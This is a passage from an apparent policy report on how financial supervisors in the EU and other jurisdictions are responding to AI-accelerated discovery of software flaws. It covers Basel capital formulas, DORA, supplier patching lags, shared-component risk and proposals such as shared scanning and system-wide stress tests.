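Banks also hold capital against operational risk, but the amount hardly responds to the threat. The Basel Committee's formula starts from the business indicator, a measure of a bank's size based mainly on its income from interest, fees and trading over three years. The charge is 12% of the first €1 billion, 15% of the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% of anything above that. For a bank with an indicator of €2 billion:

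12% × €1 billion + 15% × €1 billion = €120 million + €150 million = €270 million

This calculation does not depend on how good the bank's security is or how capable attackers have become. Two banks of the same size get the same charge, even if one patches in three days and the other takes 43.

The Basel formula can take some account of security through past losses. It multiplies the €270 million by

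ln(e − 1 + (L ÷ €270 million)^0.8)

where L is 15 times the bank's average yearly operational loss over the past ten years. If the bank has lost an average of €18 million a year, L is €270 million, the multiplier is exactly 1 and the charge stays the same. If one terrible year raises the average to €36 million, the multiplier becomes about 1.24 and the charge rises to €335 million.

The Committee lets each jurisdiction fix the multiplier at 1, and the EU has in effect done so. Larger EU banks must still record their losses, but the losses don't change this charge. The bank in the example would need €270 million both before and after its year of heavy losses. Even if the multiplier varied with losses, the capital requirement would rise only after an attack had caused them, so it could not reflect a threat that has just become worse.

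Supervisors can compensate for this at individual banks. After its annual review, the ECB sets each bank a Pillar 2 requirement, which is extra capital for risks that the common formulas miss or underestimate. According to the ECB, this requirement averaged about 2.1% of risk-weighted assets in the 2025 review, out of overall requirements and guidance of 15.6%. For a bank with €20 billion of risk-weighted assets, 2.1% is €420 million, and raising the requirement by a quarter of a percentage point would add €50 million.

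So far the ECB does not seem to have used this tool much against cyber risk. The 2026 review found weaknesses at most lenders, as Walker reported, yet the ECB (2026) kept capital requirements "broadly stable" for 2027, while naming operational resilience as a priority. A stable average could still include increases for a few weak banks. The ECB can also impose qualitative measures, which are instructions to fix a problem, and operational risk was one of their main subjects in 2025.

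Ordering a bank to fix a weakness usually works better than raising its capital requirement. But a higher requirement is useful when a bank keeps missing its deadlines, because shareholders notice it, and that may get the repair finished.

### How other authorities compare

Crisanto and colleagues compared the responses of authorities in the EU and ten other jurisdictions. The table shows the EU and the seven others with the most developed responses or the largest financial centres.

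| Jurisdiction | Label for the threat | Main instrument in 2026 | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | ICT risk | ECB letter and ESAs' statement, under DORA | Action plans from the largest banks; faster patching and detection |
| UK | Cyber resilience | Joint statement by the finance ministry and two regulators | Action on governance, flaws, suppliers, access and recovery |
| US | Cybersecurity risk | Federal Reserve speeches and testimony | Regular contact between supervisors and banks, with flexibility for firms |
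| Canada | Technology risk | Bulletins from the banking supervisor | Timely information for boards on how faster attacks affect defences |
| Australia | Cyber, third-party, concentration and sovereign access risk | Letters from two regulators | A more urgent response and stronger basic security |
| Hong Kong | Cyber risk | Supervisory circular | A review of defences against attacks at machine speed, and better recovery |
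| Singapore | AI-enabled cyber threats | Taskforce of the regulator and the banks' association | Shared information and joint guidance |
| Japan | AI-related cyber threats | Formal request from the regulator and the central bank | Short-term protective measures |

Supervisors in different jurisdictions differ more in their terminology than in what they require. A bank with branches in London, Toronto and Hong Kong would find supervisors referring to cyber resilience in one city and technology risk in another, but it could use much the same patching and recovery programme in all three.

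The authorities differ more in how firmly they ask. The ECB wanted a written plan from each large bank by a fixed date. Singapore's main response was a taskforce in which banks and the regulator develop guidance together. In Germany, the financial supervisor BaFin created a division for "IT spotlight" inspections, which cover a narrow subject and take far less time than a full review. Shorter inspections are practical because the threat can change considerably before a long one ends.

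US federal bank supervisors have asked for the least. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress in June that frontier models had dramatically sped up the discovery of flaws. But according to Crisanto and colleagues, she has mainly called for supervisors to follow developments, talk to banks of all sizes and review their own approach. New York State's financial regulator has been more specific, issuing guidance on extra measures for periods of heightened cyber threat. Pape sees the ECB's letter as a preview of what US regulators may eventually demand.

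The US government has put more effort into shared services. An executive order set up Gold Eagle, a clearing house that coordinates how organisations find, confirm and patch flaws in critical infrastructure. The order also gives eligible operators, including banks, more access to the government's security tools. It does not require AI developers to get a licence before releasing a model.

Hong Kong and Japan have also set up groups in which authorities, banks and technology experts exchange information about the threat. In Australia, APRA has encouraged organisations with early access to frontier models to share with their peers what they learn about flaws and defences. This could help small banks that have no access, if the information reaches them before attackers find the same flaws.

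### How strong is the convergence?

Crisanto and colleagues conclude that authorities are converging on their existing frameworks, and the documents support this. In most of them, authorities ask for quicker patching, better recovery and more attention from boards.

The authorities copy from and consult one another, so this should not be read as many independent judgements that the existing rules are enough. Buch's letter, for instance, ends with a list of guidance from Singapore, Canada, Australia and the UK, and the ECB discusses the subject with other authorities in the Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board. Crisanto and colleagues also published their review only five months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, too soon for almost any authority to have adopted new rules, even if it thought the existing ones inadequate.

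Australia's approach is the clearest departure. Crisanto and colleagues write that APRA "has gone further" with its longer list of risks, though within its existing supervision. In August, after a series of meetings with the industry, APRA and the securities regulator ASIC also published a preparedness checklist for boards.

Hong Kong's monetary authority is working with banks on what may be a more lasting addition, a new framework for testing cyber resilience that focuses on response and recovery.

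## Whether rules for single firms can contain a shared risk

The ESAs call the EU's existing rules a "solid foundation", while the ESRB warns that "no fully effective mitigation framework" exists for AI-driven attacks on many firms at once, which could raise systemic cyber risk permanently. The ESAs evidently see no conflict, since their press release of 7 July welcomed the ESRB's warning and praised the existing rules in the next paragraph (ESAs, 2026).

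Both assessments can be true, because DORA mostly regulates firms one at a time while the ESRB worries about what happens to all of them together. Suppose two countries have 100 banks each, and every bank has a 1% chance of a serious outage this year. In the first country the banks use different software, so about one bank will have an outage. In the second, all 100 banks use the same payment program, and the only danger is a flaw in it. The second country has a 99% chance of no outage and a 1% chance that all 100 banks stop on the same day.

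A supervisor who inspected these banks individually would find the same 1% risk at each. Better controls might halve that risk in both countries, which would be well worth doing, but the second country would still face a complete shutdown, though it would be half as likely.

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more optimistic, describing the EU's cybersecurity laws as robust to new technology and threats "if implemented effectively". Many banks have not yet done so, judging by the ECB review that Walker reported on, so stricter enforcement would remove part of the danger. Four gaps would remain even if every financial firm complied.

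### Who pays to find a shared flaw

Aldasoro and colleagues argue that firms may look for too few flaws and disclose too few of those they find, because most of the benefit goes to others. Economists call such a benefit to others an externality. Suppose 200 banks use the same payment program, and a hidden flaw in it will cost each of them €50,000 this year on average. A thorough search would cost €300,000 and save the banks €10 million in total. But a bank that paid for the search alone would save only €50,000, so each bank waits for another to do it.

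To disclose a flaw, the bank's staff have to document it, convince the program's maker that it is real and keep it secret until the patch comes out. The bank's competitors then get the same patch without doing this work.

AI models weaken this argument by making the search cheaper. If the search cost €10,000, any one of the 200 banks would gain by paying for it alone. People also now seem to be finding flaws in popular software faster than they can confirm and fix them. Anthropic had disclosed only 1,596 of its roughly 23,000 findings in open-source software, about 7%, according to UK Finance (2026), the trade association for British banks.

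The externality also applies to fixing open-source software, since a volunteer who fixes a component protects thousands of companies that pay nothing. Aldasoro and colleagues note that most bug bounty programmes, which pay people for reporting flaws, are reducing their payouts. This gives outside researchers less reason to help.

The original worry about too little searching probably applies most to specialised financial software. An AI company that wants to improve security will naturally start with a web browser or an operating system. It may never look at a settlement program that only 30 banks use, and it may not be able to get its source code.

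### Software makers and AI developers

A bank can't install a patch until its supplier has written it. *EU cyber scores look healthy* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in which 45% of IT service providers took more than three months to patch critical systems. Not all of these companies serve banks, but the figure suggests that a bank that aims to patch within three days could easily depend on a supplier that takes 90 days.

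On 3 December, Clancy (2026), in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*, reported calls for the authorities to develop "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by big tech. A patch can be poor because it is late or faulty, and a small bank can do little about either problem.

The ESAs' list of critical suppliers includes no specialist AI developer, and ESMA's chair, Verena Ross, declined in April to say whether AI providers might be added, according to Insurance Journal's *Europe’s Markets Watchdog Warns Cyber Threats Are Growing* (2026). She also said that authorities needed to "up our game" and build the expertise to oversee the companies already on the list.

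Two general EU laws fill part of this gap. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including the misuse of their models in cyberattacks. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require better safeguards and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. As a last resort, it can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the EU market.

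These powers are stronger than those the ESAs have over critical suppliers, and they apply whether or not any bank uses the model. But even a recall order would not affect copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro that people have already downloaded. The ESRB is also cautious about how much the AI Act can do for financial stability, writing that the Act's interpretation and enforcement offer "possible avenues" for addressing some of the ESRB's concerns.

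The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, addresses the complaint about patching more directly. It requires manufacturers to build security into the hardware and software they sell in the EU and deal with vulnerabilities throughout a product's life. It also covers financial firms that put such products on the market themselves, which could include a bank that sells payment software to shops.

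The Act does not fully apply until 11 December 2027. If the present lag holds, an open-weight model as good as GPT-6.2 Astra could be available six to nine months before then. The Act regulates products as they come onto the market, so it will probably do less for the old programs that banks already run. Since its duties fall mainly on manufacturers, it is also unlikely to speed up patches from unpaid volunteers.

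The request for "quick and dirty" answers is understandable, because a year is a long time to wait. Supervisors could, for example, publish how long each major vendor takes to fix critical flaws. They would need to take some care, because a vendor could improve its score by rushing out bad patches, but banks would at least know how quickly a vendor fixes flaws before buying from it.

### Costs that small firms cannot spread

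The ESRB gives licences for security tools, specialist staff and dealing with regulators as examples of costs that do not shrink with the size of a firm. If a basic security programme cost €3 million a year, it would take 0.03% of revenue at a bank that earns €10 billion and 10% at one that earns €30 million.

The largest US banks had the money and staff to strengthen their defences in the spring. Goldman Sachs already had Claude Mythos Preview in April and was working with Anthropic to use it defensively, according to American Banker's *Global regulators weigh cybersecurity reality of Mythos*. The Next Web's *US regulators pause bank cyber exams* reports that Wall Street banks assigned hundreds of staff to the work. Deloitte, which sells advice to financial firms, argues that mid-sized institutions can't copy this response and shouldn't try, because they have no spare staff for an emergency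 team and can't quickly fix slow patching.

DORA's proportionality rule lowers small firms' compliance costs but not their exposure to attack. Many of them would be better off renting their main systems from a supplier that installs each patch for all its customers at once. If the supplier is quick, 50 small banks can be as well patched as a large one. But they would all depend on the same company, so a mistake there would stop all 50.

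The ESRB suggests that existing industry groups could use frontier models on behalf of their members. If 30 banks shared the €3 million programme, each would pay €100,000. A shared team could search the banks' common software for flaws, identify the urgent ones and test patches once for everyone. Installing the patches would be harder for the team, because each bank connects its systems differently.

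### What supplier registers miss

Suppose three banks buy payment programs from three different companies, and all three programs use the same open-source component to read messages. The banks' DORA registers of technology contracts list three unrelated suppliers, but an attacker who finds a flaw in the component can break into all three banks.

The ESRB warns that the registers may miss open-source components and suppliers further down the chain. Some financial firms do not have to keep a register, so even perfect registers would not cover the whole system. The unrecorded part could be large. The European Commission cites a report by the security company Black Duck in which 98% of codebases contained open-source code. In the industries that run critical infrastructure, about 80% of codebases contained a high-risk or critical vulnerability.

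AI models add to the problem. The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten of the euro area's largest banks already use generative AI. A bank may use a model directly, through a cloud company or inside a program it bought for another purpose, but only direct use would be obvious from a contract.

The ESAs can reply that firms must keep inventories of their own systems, and that their July statement encourages firms to map open-source libraries and other dependencies. But each bank's inventory stays inside the bank. To find out that three banks share a component, a supervisor would have to collect and compare all three lists, each of which may contain thousands of components and change with every update.

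The Commission has asked ENISA to map the open-source components that matter most to critical infrastructure. This is probably more practical than collecting component lists from 22,000 financial firms, though the map could omit a component that only banks use. Whoever holds the map will have to protect it well, because it would show an attacker where to look first.

### Proposals for a shared defence

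Authorities and industry bodies have proposed six main measures that go beyond the single firm.

| Measure | Main supporters | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared scanning for flaws | Aldasoro and colleagues; European Commission | An open-source pilot planned for late 2026 |
| Early access to models for defenders | Aldasoro and colleagues; ESRB; European Commission | EU guidance planned for late 2026 |
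| Testing of models before release | Aldasoro and colleagues; European Commission | An EU testing capacity planned for 2027 |
| Tolerance of planned downtime | Institute of International Finance | Still an industry proposal |
| System-wide stress tests | Bank of England | AI scenarios in preparation |
| Cross-border crisis coordination | ESRB; Bank of England; G7 | An EU framework in operation |

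Most of the EU's plans are voluntary. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told reporters that no new legislation would accompany the Action Plan, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*.

Shared scanning would deal with the externality directly. If 200 banks each scanned the same component, they would pay 200 times for the same work and overwhelm its maintainers with duplicate reports. Under the Commission's pilot, governments, companies and operators of critical infrastructure would sponsor particular open-source projects and supply skilled people or AI tools to help the maintainers find and fix flaws. Help with fixing flaws is more valuable than help with finding them, because reports already arrive faster than maintainers can deal with them. But a bank can still leave the sponsoring to others, which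 is the problem the scheme was supposed to solve. A small compulsory fee for every large user would be fairer, but nobody seems to have proposed one.

Early access to frontier models gives defenders a head start. The Bank of England lists differences in access among the reasons cyber risk has increased, and the ESRB wants access for every EU member state and every part of the financial sector. The Commission plans a blueprint that will not bind developers. It will include criteria for who qualifies, security conditions for users, and steps to take if a developer or a foreign government withdraws a model, as happened in June.

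Wider access increases the risk of leaks, because each additional user is another place from which a model or its findings could leak. The benefit also depends on what defenders do with the time, since a bank that can't keep up with its existing patches gains little from a longer list of flaws. JPMorganChase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said in April that Mythos Preview showed that "a lot more vulnerabilities need to be fixed".

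**Testing before release** would let authorities learn what a model can do before criminals find out. Aldasoro and colleagues suggest that operators of important financial infrastructure take part, which makes sense because AISI's published test networks do not include a payment system. The Commission wants an EU body that can evaluate models, partly because most of the leading independent evaluators are outside the EU. The new body will not certify models or be able to block a release, but its findings could help the Commission use its powers under the AI Act. Testing takes developers time. It also requires a good deal of trust, because if an operator let a new model attack a copy of its settlement system, the results would be useful to anyone who stole them as well as to the operator.

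The Institute of International Finance wants others to accept planned downtime for urgent patches. This downtime is a nuisance when one bank goes offline, but it becomes a systemic event if all banks do so at once. Suppose 100 banks each need an hour offline to install the same patch. If they all do it at 3 a.m. on Sunday, almost nobody in the country can pay for anything until 4 a.m., but every bank then has the patch. If ten banks do it each night, customers hardly notice, but the last ten stay exposed nine days longer than the first ten. When attackers can exploit a flaw within a day, the shared hour looks like the better choice, and only an authority could organise it. Neither the ESRB nor the ESAs have proposed relaxing uptime requirements in their statements on frontier AI.

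System-wide stress tests can reveal failures that no single bank's test would find. For example, three banks might all plan to move their payments to the same backup supplier in an emergency, when the supplier has capacity for only one. Each plan would pass a test on its own but fail if all three banks used the supplier at once. In a letter to the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee, Bailey (2026) wrote that the Bank of England's future tests would probably put more weight on disruption at many firms at once and along shared supply chains. He added that the large number of patches could create systemic risk even without an attack, because hurried changes cause errors and outages.

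A test takes staff time and fixes nothing by itself, so much depends on what firms do afterwards. Bailey mentions two possibilities for the most important services. In a "bare metal rebuild", a firm reinstalls a system from scratch on clean machines, cut off from the infected network. A "stand-in facility" is a separate system that provides a minimum level of service in the meantime. Both would be expensive, since the equipment would sit idle most of the time. But they would help even against a zero-day that nobody could have patched, so they address the ESRB's worst case better than any increase in patching speed could. In July the Bank was still considering whether to expect them of firms.

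**Crisis coordination** has made the most progress. In December 2021 the ESRB recommended a framework for EU financial authorities to share information and respond together to a major cyber incident, and it describes the resulting platform as operational. Without the platform, one country's authority might disconnect an infected settlement system while banks in a neighbouring country were still sending payments to it. The platform presumably costs little to run compared with a stand-in payment system.

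The framework's main limit is that it connects only financial authorities, whereas the ESRB's own warning calls for a response that also includes AI developers, software makers, security companies and open-source maintainers. If shared software is attacked, they are the ones who can patch it. Outside the EU, the G7's finance ministers and central bank governors promised in May to share more information about the threat, and Bailey wrote that the group's cyber experts planned to speed up their work on AI. Aldasoro and colleagues caution that geopolitics may restrict what countries tell each other, particularly about the attackers.

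### The case against more rules

Not everyone thinks the gaps call for new duties. UK Finance shares the ECB's view that the risks are faster and larger but not new, and it recommends doing the basics consistently well. In *The Mythos moment and what it means for banking*, the Consumer Bankers Association, an American trade group, asks for guardrails that protect customers while allowing AI innovation to continue. But it also wants regulators and banks to understand what would happen if an important AI provider changed its model, suffered an outage or became hard to replace.

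Some supervisors seem to take a fairly similar view. François-Louis Michaud, the head of the EBA, said in April that not everything was "fine and perfect" but "we are not starting from scratch", according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026). Even the ESRB's warning adds no legal duties, though the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) reads it as raising what supervisors expect of firms under existing laws.

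The best evidence that supervision can be too heavy is that in May the Federal Reserve and the OCC paused some cyber examinations of the largest US banks so that the banks could concentrate on patching. Claims Journal's *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (2026) reports that the delay would also give banks more time to understand the new models. The pause implies that examinations were taking up people the banks needed for their defence. But it also meant that regulators learned less about banks' weaknesses just when those weaknesses had become more dangerous, so a pause makes more sense for a few weeks than for a year.

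The Bank of England has been more willing to question the rules. Bailey wrote that firms should not treat frontier AI as a minor extension of the existing threat, and that the Bank was considering whether its recovery standard was still adequate. He also announced a consultation on cyber risk management that would take frontier AI into account.

The industry's complaint is convincing when the new duties would fall on banks, especially small ones. The ESRB lists dealing with regulators as a fixed cost, so another questionnaire or yearly review would widen the gap between small firms and large ones. It would not help a bank that was waiting for a patch, or show it which components its suppliers had used. The complaint is much weaker as an argument for exempting software makers. They can fix a flaw once for all their customers, and a deadline for doing so would reduce banks' work.
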